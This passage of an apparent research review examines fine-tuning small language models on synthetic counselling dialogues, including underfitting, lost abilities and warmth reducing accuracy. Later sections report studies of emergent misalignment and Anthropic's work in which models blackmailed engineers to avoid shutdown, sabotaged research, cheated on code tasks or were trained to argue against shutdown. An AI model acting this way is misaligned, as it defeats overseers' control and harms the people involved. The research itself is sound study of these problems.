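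BN and colleagues suggest that the smaller models overfitted to affirming phrases in the synthetic data. They don't report the training loss, and one of their automatic measures is evidence against overfitting. The share of distinct words rose in all eight models after fine-tuning, whereas overfitting to stock phrases would normally lower it. They also note that a suggestion to join a support group appeared more than ten times among the replies. But Claude's own reply to the angry client contains the same suggestion, so a model that repeats it may simply have learned the data.

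Affirmation isn't necessarily a fault either. *Beyond Reflection* (2026) labelled 306,495 counsellor utterances in KokoroChat and found that affirmation was associated with higher session scores from the people playing the clients. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that what a model does besides affirming matters more than its affirming words.

BN and colleagues also write that fine-tuning helped more with plain distress, such as the panic attack, than with complicated feelings such as anger. Their counts don't support this, since the fine-tuned models won three of eight comparisons on the panic attack and four of eight on anger.

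### One expert's verdict on an empathetic chatbot

Knob, Rigatti and colleagues (2025) describe their work in *Are You Listening to Me?* as fine-tuning, but they changed the prompts and left the models' weights unchanged. The study therefore provides no evidence about training, though it is still useful for distinguishing a pleasant manner from listening.

A communication expert wrote 24 short conversations in which a listener names the speaker's feelings and the needs behind them. In one, the speaker complains about a sink full of dirty dishes. The listener notices anger and frustration, and a turn later suggests a need for reciprocity and respect. ChatGPT and Gemini then continued all 24 conversations, writing both sides. For comparison, the models also wrote conversations without guidance on empathy.

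The expert gave all four sets of generated conversations 5 out of 5 for being friendly, nice and sensible, and 1 out of 5 for empathic listening. The expert commented that the chatbot in the guided conversations was judgemental and did little to explore the speaker's feelings and needs. In the conversation about dishes, Gemini's listener went on to suggest a direct talk, then a therapist. Knob and colleagues conclude that only the guided chatbot tried to play the listener, and that it failed.

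The automatic scores looked better. VADER, which rates the sentiment of text from −1 to 1 using a word list, showed the guided conversations becoming more positive as they went on, as the expert's own had. But the same model wrote both speakers' lines, so it could make the troubled speaker cheer up whether or not the listener had helped.

The verdict comes from a single evaluator, who knew that chatbots had written the conversations. The unguided set also included small talk about a novel and a dog, so the listener had little distress to explore. The scores were the same for every set, so the comments are more informative.

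### Counselling datasets since 2025

Most counselling studies since 2025 train models on conversations that a larger model wrote. For *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), Tahir had Mistral Large write 100 sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which tries to change how people relate to difficult thoughts. He kept the 50 he rated highest. The table compares this dataset with others.

| Dataset | Size | Origin | Training | Result | Who rated the models |
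|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 10,000 single exchanges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LoRA, 3 epochs | No clear change | 116 people |
| Tahir's sessions | 50 sessions | Mistral Large | LoRA | Worse than untuned | Fine-tuned Mistral Large |
| MusPsy | 1,400 clients | GPT-4o, from published case reports | LoRA, 2 epochs | Better than rival models | GPT-4o |
| Graph2Counsel | 760 sessions | GPT-4o, from diagrams of real therapy | LoRA | Mostly better than rival models | GPT-4o |
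| KokoroChat | 6,589 sessions | Role-play by counsellors | 1 epoch | Learned brief replies | GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini |

Only TIDE had people rate the fine-tuned models. For MusPsy and Graph2Counsel, experts judged the training conversations and GPT-4o judged the models. Ratings of the conversations can differ from ratings of the models trained on them. Four clinicians ranked Graph2Counsel's sessions first and MAGneT's last on specificity, competence, authenticity and flow, yet the model that Mandal and colleagues trained on MAGneT came second on single replies, as described earlier.

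The results show that a small dataset can beat a large one. On single replies, the model trained on 760 Graph2Counsel sessions scored 4.26 out of 5 for empathy, while the one trained on 31,577 CACTUS sessions scored 3.94. In longer simulated sessions, Graph2Counsel's advantage over SQPsychConv shrank to almost nothing (3.81 against 3.80 out of 4). The main comparisons leave out the untuned model, so they rank the datasets but don't show whether fine-tuning on any of them helped.

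*ODRA* (2026) also omits untuned models, on the grounds that their long replies inflate scores from GPT-based judges. This is a reasonable worry. On the quality scale used in *When Less Is More*, human counsellors' brief replies in Chinese averaged 0.46 out of a possible 2.25, while GPT-5.4's long ones averaged 2.23.

Better synthetic data still falls short of professional work. *CounselTraj* (2026) expanded existing synthetic conversations into 10,964 longer ones. Three psychology students preferred the expanded versions to the originals in more than 70% of judgements. But the expanded versions lost to dialogues from professional books in 46% of judgements, tied in 26% and won in 28%.

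None of these studies isolates the effect of adding more counselling conversations. *DemMA* (2026) comes closest, although its model plays a person with dementia. The study fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on datasets of different scales. Going from short to medium-length dialogues improved the results most, especially how well emotions made sense across turns, and longer dialogues added little. A wider range of topics improved medical consistency and the handling of memory. Authenticity changed relatively little, which fits the idea that style needs less variety than behaviour does.

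### Imitation, preferences and simulated clients

Tahir fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on his 50 sessions, once with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and once with ORPO, which also makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. Each version then held 150 simulated sessions of 25 turns with patients played by GPT-5 mini.

| Version | Fidelity to the therapy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
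| Untuned | 26.26 | 5.45 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.12 | 4.72 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning | 24.79 | 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.48 | 5.76 |

ORPO improved the model, whereas supervised fine-tuning made it worse. Tahir argues that ORPO taught the process of therapy while supervised fine-tuning taught its content. A simpler possibility is that the rejected replies gave ORPO extra information. The judge was a version of Mistral Large, the model that had written the training sessions. However, a bias towards its own style can't easily explain the ranking, because supervised fine-tuning copies that style most directly.

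Written reasoning helped the supervised version here, but it lowered scores in *ODRA*, particularly with resistant clients. *ODRA* mainly attributes the drop to a dataset too small to teach the underlying reasoning. It also suggests that the model had learned to follow its method so closely that sessions went off course when clients disrupted that method.

*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) compares fine-tuning with prompting for motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps a reluctant client find reasons to change. It measures each version of Qwen3 8B by its win rate against the untuned model on two qualities, staying in tune with the client and keeping sight of the goal. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

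| Version | Win rate, in tune with the client | Win rate, keeping to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with an added instruction | 81% | 45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good replies | 52% | 35% |
| Preference training against confrontation | 61% | 40% |

Instructing the model to go along with the client's resistance improved attunement more than either kind of training did. The comparison doesn't include the best possible training method and wasn't meant to, according to the paper, but it shows that the untuned model already had much of the ability. Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model only with a poorly prompted one could easily credit the training with a gain that a sentence in the prompt would have produced.

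Several projects use imitation only as a first stage. *Empathy-R1* (2025) uses it to teach a written reasoning format, with 200 examples that a psychology professional had checked. The paper reports that imitation can leave replies "somewhat rigid", so reinforcement learning follows. *MIThinker* (2026) divides training in the same way. After imitation, the model's private notes on what to say next had the right structure but limited accuracy.

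Simulated conversations can be used to reward a reply for what happens after it, as in *CollabLLM*. *RLVER* (2025) uses changes in a simulated user's emotions as the reward. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) adds a reward for moving to the next stage of counselling and makes it larger when the client's emotional score is high, so the reward depends on the timing of the move.

The simulator and the judge also limit what the model can learn. In *RLVER*, models trained with more demanding simulated users did consistently worse than those trained with ordinary ones. *TherapyGym* (2026) uses a therapy-skills judge's scores as the reward and expands 106 patient profiles to 13,093 for training. A higher score from that judge would be weak evidence of better counselling, because the model was trained to raise that score.

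If a model starts out weak because it had limited supervised data, reinforcement learning may not fix it. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) reports that this was hard to do in preliminary experiments. However, its dialogues were task-oriented and labelled with emotions, and the paper didn't vary the amount of data systematically.

### Underfitting or poor data

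The settings in the post-traumatic stress study make underfitting likely. BN and colleagues used a LoRA learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the best rate in the customer tasks described earlier. With 6,000 examples, a batch size of 8 and three epochs, training took about 2,250 updates, so a weight could move by at most about 0.02. Other counselling projects used LoRA rates 10 to 20 times higher. Wang and colleagues used 0.0002 for MusPsy, and *ODRA* used the same rate. *When Clients Stop Following* used 0.0001, as did *PEER* (2025), which trained on 6,047 support dialogues.

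The outputs also suggest that fine-tuning changed little. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the similarity between each model's replies and Claude's rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. Overfitting to Claude's manner would probably have produced a larger rise. Some small models wrote garbled phrases such as "Humanning the past", so the raters were partly judging whether a reply made sense.

However, fixing the learning rate would not have taught the models to explore a feeling. In all six of its replies in the survey, Claude suggests a technique, a small task, a support group or something similar, and it never asks what the experience was like. A model that learned these examples perfectly would offer comfort and then advice, much like the assistant in the invented exchange.

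The examples may also teach a model to guess. Claude saw the client's background when it wrote its replies, but BN and colleagues prompted the small models with only the message. The angry client says that a woman left him alone, and Claude recommends a group for widowers. Nobody can tell from the message alone whether she died or moved out. A counsellor would find out, but a model trained on this pair has to guess. Each example has only one reply, so the data can't show a model how to wait and ask later.

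Poor data explains other weak results more directly. Models trained on synthetic counselling rarely gave brief replies because their data had almost none. In *Rolling With Resistance*, supervised fine-tuning made the model clearly worse at keeping to the goal, so too few updates can't be the whole problem. The survey *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) also warns that supervised fine-tuning can reduce a model's flexibility and exaggerate biases in the data.

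### The claimed ceiling for small models

BN and colleagues propose that small models face an "empathy ceiling", because Claude's replies still won about three-quarters of the comparisons after the small models were fine-tuned. This shows a gap between Claude and the small models under one training recipe. To show a ceiling, they would have needed to find that better training and more data no longer helped. They also tested no model sizes between their largest small model and Claude.

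Within the range of sizes tested, model size made no visible difference to how much fine-tuning helped. The four models with about 3 billion parameters or more improved in 11 of 24 comparisons, and so did the four smaller ones. The fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3.65 out of 5 for its reply to the angry client, ahead of larger models.

In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect of size in Pythia, a family of base models from 2023. They fine-tuned all the weights on 10,000 conversations from each of three general chat datasets, for up to ten epochs, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. GPT-4 scored how well the models recognised what the user wanted. Themis, a model trained to grade text, scored on a five-point scale how well they kept to the context.

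| Parameters | Recognising intent, before | Recognising intent, after | Keeping context, before | Keeping context, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 410 million | 1.09 | 4.45 | 1.03 | 3.05 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.06 | 6.37 | 1.06 | 3.93 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.65 | 6.47 | 1.39 | 4.18 |
| 6.9 billion | 1.75 | 7.56 | 1.30 | 4.33 |

Larger models generally gained more, but most of the difference appears below 1.4 billion parameters. The smallest model barely improved, which is the best evidence here that size can limit what fine-tuning achieves.

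The scores provide little evidence about particular skills. GPT-4 graded four aspects of dialogue, and its grades for any two aspects correlated at about 0.90 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may not have been telling the aspects apart. Because these are base models, much of the gain probably came from learning to answer at all. No score measured whether a model withheld advice or let someone finish.

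Tahir's experiment is the most direct evidence against a ceiling at 3 billion parameters, because the same model on the same 50 sessions got worse with one method and better with another. Size may still have mattered for reinforcement learning, which he abandoned after repeated failures that he blamed partly on the small model. But for supervised fine-tuning of models above about 1 billion parameters, size is the least supported of the three explanations. Underfitting probably explains much of the null result on TIDE. Examples that seldom show listening are a problem in most of the synthetic datasets.

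## Behaviour outside the training conversations

A company that fine-tunes a model to sound caring in support chats will probably also rely on it for facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025) tested whether such training makes models less accurate. They rewrote every chatbot reply in 1,617 real conversations with people (3,667 pairs of messages) to be warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five chat models from 2024, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, for two epochs.

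The warm models made more mistakes than the untuned ones. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on prompts about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between warm and untuned models was 6.8 points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

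General damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain this. Scores on broad knowledge and maths tests hardly changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies. The cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the untuned models to 13 points better. Asking a model for warmth in the prompt caused similar but smaller and less consistent harm.

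Since the rewriting was meant to preserve content, the training data shouldn't have taught the models false answers. Gaps in the data are a more likely cause. If few of the conversations contain a sad user who is also wrong, a model can fit the data by learning either "be warm" or "be warm and agree". A developer could add conversations in which the assistant is kind and still corrects the user.

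### Abilities lost in fine-tuning

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. O'Neill and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model on all four of their customer tasks after their longest runs, of eight epochs. Training raised a model's score on its own task by 0.32 to 0.66 for docs, support and security, but barely at all for leasing, where the untuned models already did well. Every model's scores fell on all three tasks it hadn't trained on, by 0.05 to 0.44. The drops may be smaller after the two epochs that the researchers recommend.

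The researchers also used IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, on which the untuned 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78. After full fine-tuning on the support task, Qwen3 8B scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. The researchers attribute most of the loss to fine-tuning itself rather than to the number of epochs, but in this example most of it came after the second epoch. Scores fell with more epochs in about half the combinations of model, method and task, and LoRA did not protect against this. The eight-epoch run without learning-rate decay ended with an IFEval score of 0.15, compared with 0.39 with decay, so keeping the updates large for so long probably causes some of the damage.

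The source of the training replies can also affect performance outside the training conversations. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B on single questions and answers, with the answers reworded by either the model itself or another model. The untuned model scored 73% to 74% on the science test GPQA, compared with 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered the score about as little as the model's own, so closeness to the model's usual writing seems to matter more than the writer's ability. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the intended behaviour more strongly, and the difference between writers was not clear on a broad knowledge test.

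Mixing some of the model's own replies into the training data can limit the damage. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this with Qwen3 32B and 9,963 examples in which Claude Opus answers questions from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less willing to do harm for its own benefit. The last column averages how often the model committed murder or smuggled out protected material in fictional scenarios.

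| Training | GPQA | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's examples | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's examples mixed with 2,956 of the model's own replies to generic prompts | 69% | 4% |
| The model's own replies after Claude's examples | 71% | 41% |

Training on the mixture kept both the science score and the new behaviour. Training on the model's own replies afterwards restored the score but erased the behaviour. That run had a separate history, so only the direction of the difference is reliable. Generic replies written by Claude Sonnet didn't restore the score.

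Many of the lost points came from missing answers. After all its weights were trained on Claude's examples, the model gave a readable final answer to about 71% of questions, down from 98% before training. It was also less accurate on the questions it finished. For 3,000 dialogues, the same mixing ratio would mean adding about 900 ordinary requests with the model's own replies. The study did not test this ratio on multi-turn conversation.

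### Narrow data and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can also introduce behaviour that the examples never show. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task leads to broad misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the implied reason for writing the code mattered more than the code itself.

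The kind of misconduct depends on the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things. In the persona subspace study, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misconduct.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the datasets. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misconduct, but this recovery largely vanished once the study controlled for reply length. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents didn't reliably cause broad misconduct, but synthetic questions and answers made from the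 same content did.

General tests can also miss misconduct that a model learned in fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data, or following it with harmless training, stopped general tests from detecting the problem, but the models still misbehaved on prompts resembling the original training data. A developer who suspects that some support replies in the training data were careless or dishonest should therefore test the model on similar support requests as well as general questions.

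### Teaching Claude Why

Broad generalisation can also work in the developer's favour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that chat models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its later work, gives the highest rate as 96%, for Claude Opus 4. The company blames gaps in the model's training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and didn't show the model how to behave when it could use tools and act for itself.

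In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. They then measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
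| Similar scenarios, with replies that also discuss values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In each of the first dataset's roughly 10,000 transcripts, the assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the test. Training on them reduced misconduct by only seven points. For the next dataset, Kutasov and colleagues generated the replies with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules and human decisions, then removed the instructions before training. These replies explained why the assistant was resisting, and misconduct fell to 3%. A comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

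One reason for the weak first result may be that the model had little to learn from its own replies. Kutasov and colleagues sampled them from the model and kept the good ones. If the model already behaves well in a share g of its replies, learning to avoid the rest lowers the average loss by

−ln g

per reply. At g = 0.78, that is 0.25 nats, spread over a transcript of about 3,000 tokens. The model might therefore have underfitted the lesson even on the training scenarios. Its misconduct rate on those scenarios would settle the matter, but the researchers report only the rate on the test. Replies written under extra instructions differ from the model's usual ones in many more places, which gives the loss more to work with.

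### Three million tokens of advice

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One example comes from a cybersecurity architect for a power grid, who wants automated defences to act without waiting for human approval. The assistant explains the risks, suggests ways to speed up approval and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Kutasov and colleagues built the dataset in six steps:

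1. They split Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should think and behave, into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each situation.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the prompt.
5. Claude wrote a reply under extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to follow it more closely.

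Leaving out step 4 gave a misconduct rate of 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 gave 19%, nearly as high as with no training. The full pipeline's rate was therefore about 1%, although the study's introduction gives it as zero.

The 3 million tokens of advice data matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-test data, which the researchers describe as a 28-fold gain in efficiency. Not all of this gain comes from the change of subject. The near-test replies were generated using extra instructions, apparently without the final rewrite, and the advice data barely worked without that step. Comparing the two datasets with rewritten replies in both would show how much the subject matters. But the advice-trained model did better than the near-test models on a broader assessment of misconduct, so its improvement wasn't confined to the three scenarios.

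Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of conversations. The appendix contains one randomly chosen example of about 850 words, made up of a system message, one user message and one reply. At 1.3 tokens per word, 3 million tokens would make about 2,700 conversations of that length. If the conversations were as long as the near-test transcripts, there would be only 1,000. By either estimate, the dataset is in the range of a few thousand examples.

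### Documents and chats for teaching facts

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. For comparison, they turned each document into a chat in which a user asked a question and the assistant answered with nearly the same text. Models trained on the documents learned facts about the constitution better and invented fewer. The two formats differed much less on open-ended questions about values.

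They suggest that a model readily learns facts from documents because most of its earlier training worked that way. Chats may teach it that the assistant makes confident statements about a subject, even without the knowledge to support them. This may partly explain why KnowSLM's small question-and-answer sets taught tone more easily than facts. But Anthropic's document collections were much larger than a few thousand dialogues, and the largest had about 350 million tokens, so the result doesn't show that a small company should write documents instead.

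### Limits of the Claude result

Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test scenarios. Training made this existing behaviour more reliable, which is different from teaching the model to recognise when a grieving person wants advice. The study did not test clarifying questions or listening, and the published advice example has only one reply, so the example provides no evidence about long conversations.

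The experiments mainly used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations' models may respond differently and that the tests can't rule out misconduct in other situations. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but the training of those models combined several methods, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the advice data.

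### Stating the reason in smaller models

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea independently with a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 150 maths problems answered this way for ten epochs, or about 50 updates, then asked it questions about subjects such as gifts and food. In some versions, each training reply began with an extra sentence.

| Opening sentence in training replies | Boxed answers outside maths |
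|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A rule that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| A remark that this is one question from a larger set | 62.5% |
| A promise of full effort | 44.5% |
| Other neutral sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

When the training replies stated the rule, the habit carried over almost completely to other subjects. This worked equally well when training gave no weight to the boxed answer itself (97.4%), so the model must have learned the habit largely through the stated rule. But a remark unrelated to boxes produced more than half the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this result, which means that comparing replies with and without reasons can overstate what the reasons contribute.

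Concern for animals followed a similar pattern in an experiment with 2,500 single-turn examples based on 500 prompts. Versions of the model trained on advice that mentioned animal suffering showed more concern on new prompts than a version trained on the same recommendations with purely practical reasons. The model answered programming and factual questions normally. In another experiment, 1,362 single-turn examples taught a model to argue against being shut down. It kept doing so in conversations of up to eight turns, most strongly when the training replies had given explicit first-person reasons.

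Reasons don't always help. In the finance task studied by Su and Healey, adding a one-sentence reason for each choice between asking and answering lowered the rate of correct final answers. A model that has learned a rule such as "always box the answer" can apply it in every conversation, but a reason for asking a question helps only if the model can tell whether that reason applies to the current one.

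### Training a lasting character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to change a model's whole manner with generated data. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one. A larger model played the character to generate the preferred replies, and the model being trained generated the rejected ones. After this preference training, each model generated 10,000 texts describing its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. One epoch of supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts took 375 updates.

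The researchers tested whether the character lasted by inserting a neutral first reply from the untuned model and having the fine-tuned model continue. They then used a classifier to recognise the character in the fine-tuned model's reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means perfect recognition.

| Model | Preference training only | With the 12,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
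| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Training on the transcripts made it much harder to push the model out of character. Some of the gain may come from the additional training itself, because no comparison model was given the same number of extra updates on other data. The test also has only two turns, so it doesn't show whether the model would stay in character through a long conversation.

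Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except in the malicious character. In their results, however, Qwen2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character. Llama's score hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by nearly three points. The loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm models is therefore not inevitable, but developers can't assume they will avoid it.

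### Underfitting with side effects

A model can fail to learn when to ask a question but still ask more questions everywhere. Suppose a question is the right response at 60% of turns in the training conversations, and advice is right at the other 40%. The untuned model asks a question at 20% of turns, regardless of which response is right, so it chooses correctly 44% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8).

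A short training run may teach the model only that questions are common. If it asks questions at 60% of turns, the same rate as in the training conversations, but regardless of context, it makes the right choice 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and still badly underfits those conversations. If the new tendency isn't tied to counselling, a user who wants a line of code corrected may also get a question three times as often as before.

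A model can learn to ask more questions before it learns which turns call for one, because the general tendency doesn't depend on telling those turns apart. *CollabLLM*'s training had a similar side effect. On a task it hadn't trained on, the model asked for clarification more often, whether the question was ambiguous or clear.

Research on misconduct also suggests that broad changes start early. In the persona subspace study, the first update already pushed the model towards broad misconduct, and more strongly when the data implied worse intentions. But a barely trained trait will not necessarily be strong elsewhere. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that a trained character's frequency on prompts like the training data often predicts its frequency on other prompts. A model that has hardly become warmer in support chats will probably not be much warmer elsewhere. The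 mismatch arises when the model has learned a simple trait but not a skill that depends on context.

### Selecting a character the model already knows

These broad changes may have a common explanation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on a few thousand dialogues gives the model evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis also describes fine-tuning as selection, but of a format rather than a personality.

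Anthropic's short summary *The persona selection model* describes a Claude model that was trained to cheat on programming tasks and also began sabotaging safety research and talking of world domination. It explains that cheating suggests a malicious character. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the cheating no longer implied malice, and the talk of world domination stopped. This explanation also fits the security-course version of the insecure code.

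Measurements inside models are strong evidence that fine-tuning makes use of something already present, though they don't establish whether it amounts to a character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions associated with character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished chat model. In the persona subspace study, researchers found such directions in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during training on bad data cut misconduct from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untuned model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

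The account also fits several of the Claude results. A reply in which the Assistant explains its values gives more evidence of its character than one in which it only behaves well. Misconduct was more common when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the scenario had evoked a different character. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

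Other findings do less to settle the matter. When Maiya and colleagues trained three models to be loving, the average correlation between the models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Training may have selected the same known character in all three, but it also used the same written description and the same teacher, which would make the models more alike under almost any explanation.

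A change of character doesn't explain every result. No familiar character puts every answer in a box, and a neutral remark about a set of problems gives little reason to infer one, yet it spread the habit to more than half of the other answers. Nor does a change of character explain why Qwen's science score depended on whose wording it trained on. Rao and colleagues found sensitivity to superficial features, which suggests that some changes attributed to character may come from reply length or similar details.

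*Knowingly Wrong* describes another explanation, from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that training produces a general change because it is easier to learn than a narrow one. This is compatible with character selection, since a character already present in the model may make the general change easy to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well it behaved on that question afterwards. Either explanation could account for this finding.

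Anthropic is confident that character selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure how complete the account is, or whether it will hold as later training grows longer and more intensive. For small dialogue datasets, the account predicts that traits which usually go together in people, such as warmth and reluctance to contradict, will shift together after few examples. A rule specific to one company's support desk does not belong to such a group of traits, so the model would have to learn it from the examples alone. However, the account is easy to fit to any result, because almost any set of changes can be called a character afterwards. A stricter test would be to list, before training, the side effects that the supposed character should have and some that it should not.

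## Telling underfitting from other causes of poor conversation

When a fine-tuned model answers a grieving user with a list of tips, the reply alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The model may have learned too little from its training conversations, or those conversations may not include examples of comforting someone. Its ability to comfort may also depend on the length of the chat or the wording of the prompt.

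### Replies that hardly changed

The clearest sign of underfitting is that the fine-tuned model's replies are hard to tell from the untuned model's. This can happen because training used too few updates or too low a learning rate, or because the server never loaded the adapter. To check for the last of these, a developer can give both models the same 20 messages and always take the most probable token. If every reply is identical, the adapter probably isn't running. The training replies may also resemble what the untuned model would have written, which leaves little to learn.

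Stock empathy, such as "Your feelings are valid" in every reply, may be left over from before fine-tuning if the chat model is underfitted, or learned from the data if it is well fitted. Counting the phrase in the untuned model's replies, the training replies and the fine-tuned model's replies helps to separate the two. If it appears in 30, 5 and 28 of every 100 replies respectively, training has barely changed the model's use of the phrase. If the counts are 5, 30 and 28, the model has learned it from the data. A count well above both the untuned model's and the data's may come from overfitting, or from always taking the most probable token, which can make a common phrase appear in every reply.

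### The right tone with the wrong move

A model that sounds warm but advises when it should ask may be only partly trained, since models usually learn surface style first. But this can also happen without any fine-tuning. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. It replied to each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models scored the replies for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing the user's own account of events.

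| Change from no assigned role, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend agreed with users more and the therapist less. A fine-tuned model that comforts people and accepts whatever they say about their families may have fitted its data very well, if the people who wrote the data replied as friends would. The developer can check this by scoring the training replies on the same criteria. If those replies make the same mistake, more training will only reinforce it. Otherwise, the cause could still be underfitting or insufficient coverage.

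### A skill lost by the sixth turn

Suppose a model asks a good question in its first reply but gives tips by its sixth. If it also gives tips when tested on the sixth reply of its training conversations, it has underfitted them. But the training data may contain no sixth replies, either because every example was a single exchange or because the software cut long conversations short.

*DIAL* (2026) gives an example of missing coverage. It trained models on single-turn replies to express a requested concept, then tested them in ten-turn conversations where only the first turn named the concept. A LoRA version lost the concept from the second turn on. The main version held up better, but its overall score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. The researchers then put one to four unrelated turns before half the training requests and changed nothing else in the method. The score stayed between 1.33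 and 1.49 for all ten turns.

The model may also have had the weakness before fine-tuning. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models prompted to play a character gradually returned to their ordinary behaviour as a dialogue went on. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of earlier turns by having each model answer the same self-contained request twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation with up to eight user turns. GPT-4.1 then chose the better reply. A score of 50% means that the earlier turns made no difference, regardless of the model's general ability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.2%, GPT-5.2 47.6% and Qwen3 8B 53.2%.

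Graf and colleagues also trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct further on 10,000 multi-turn conversations, which raised its score from 30.1% to 42.9% but lowered its results on tests of instruction following and general knowledge by about five points. In simulated civic debates, *Point of Order* (2025) found that fine-tuned characters usually drifted less than prompted ones, though on one measure this was true in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

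A developer can use the *TurnWise* method by placing the same message first in one conversation and sixth in another. This works for a request that makes sense on its own, such as a question about refunds, but not for a counselling message whose meaning depends on what the client said earlier.

### A rule that works only when the prompt repeats it

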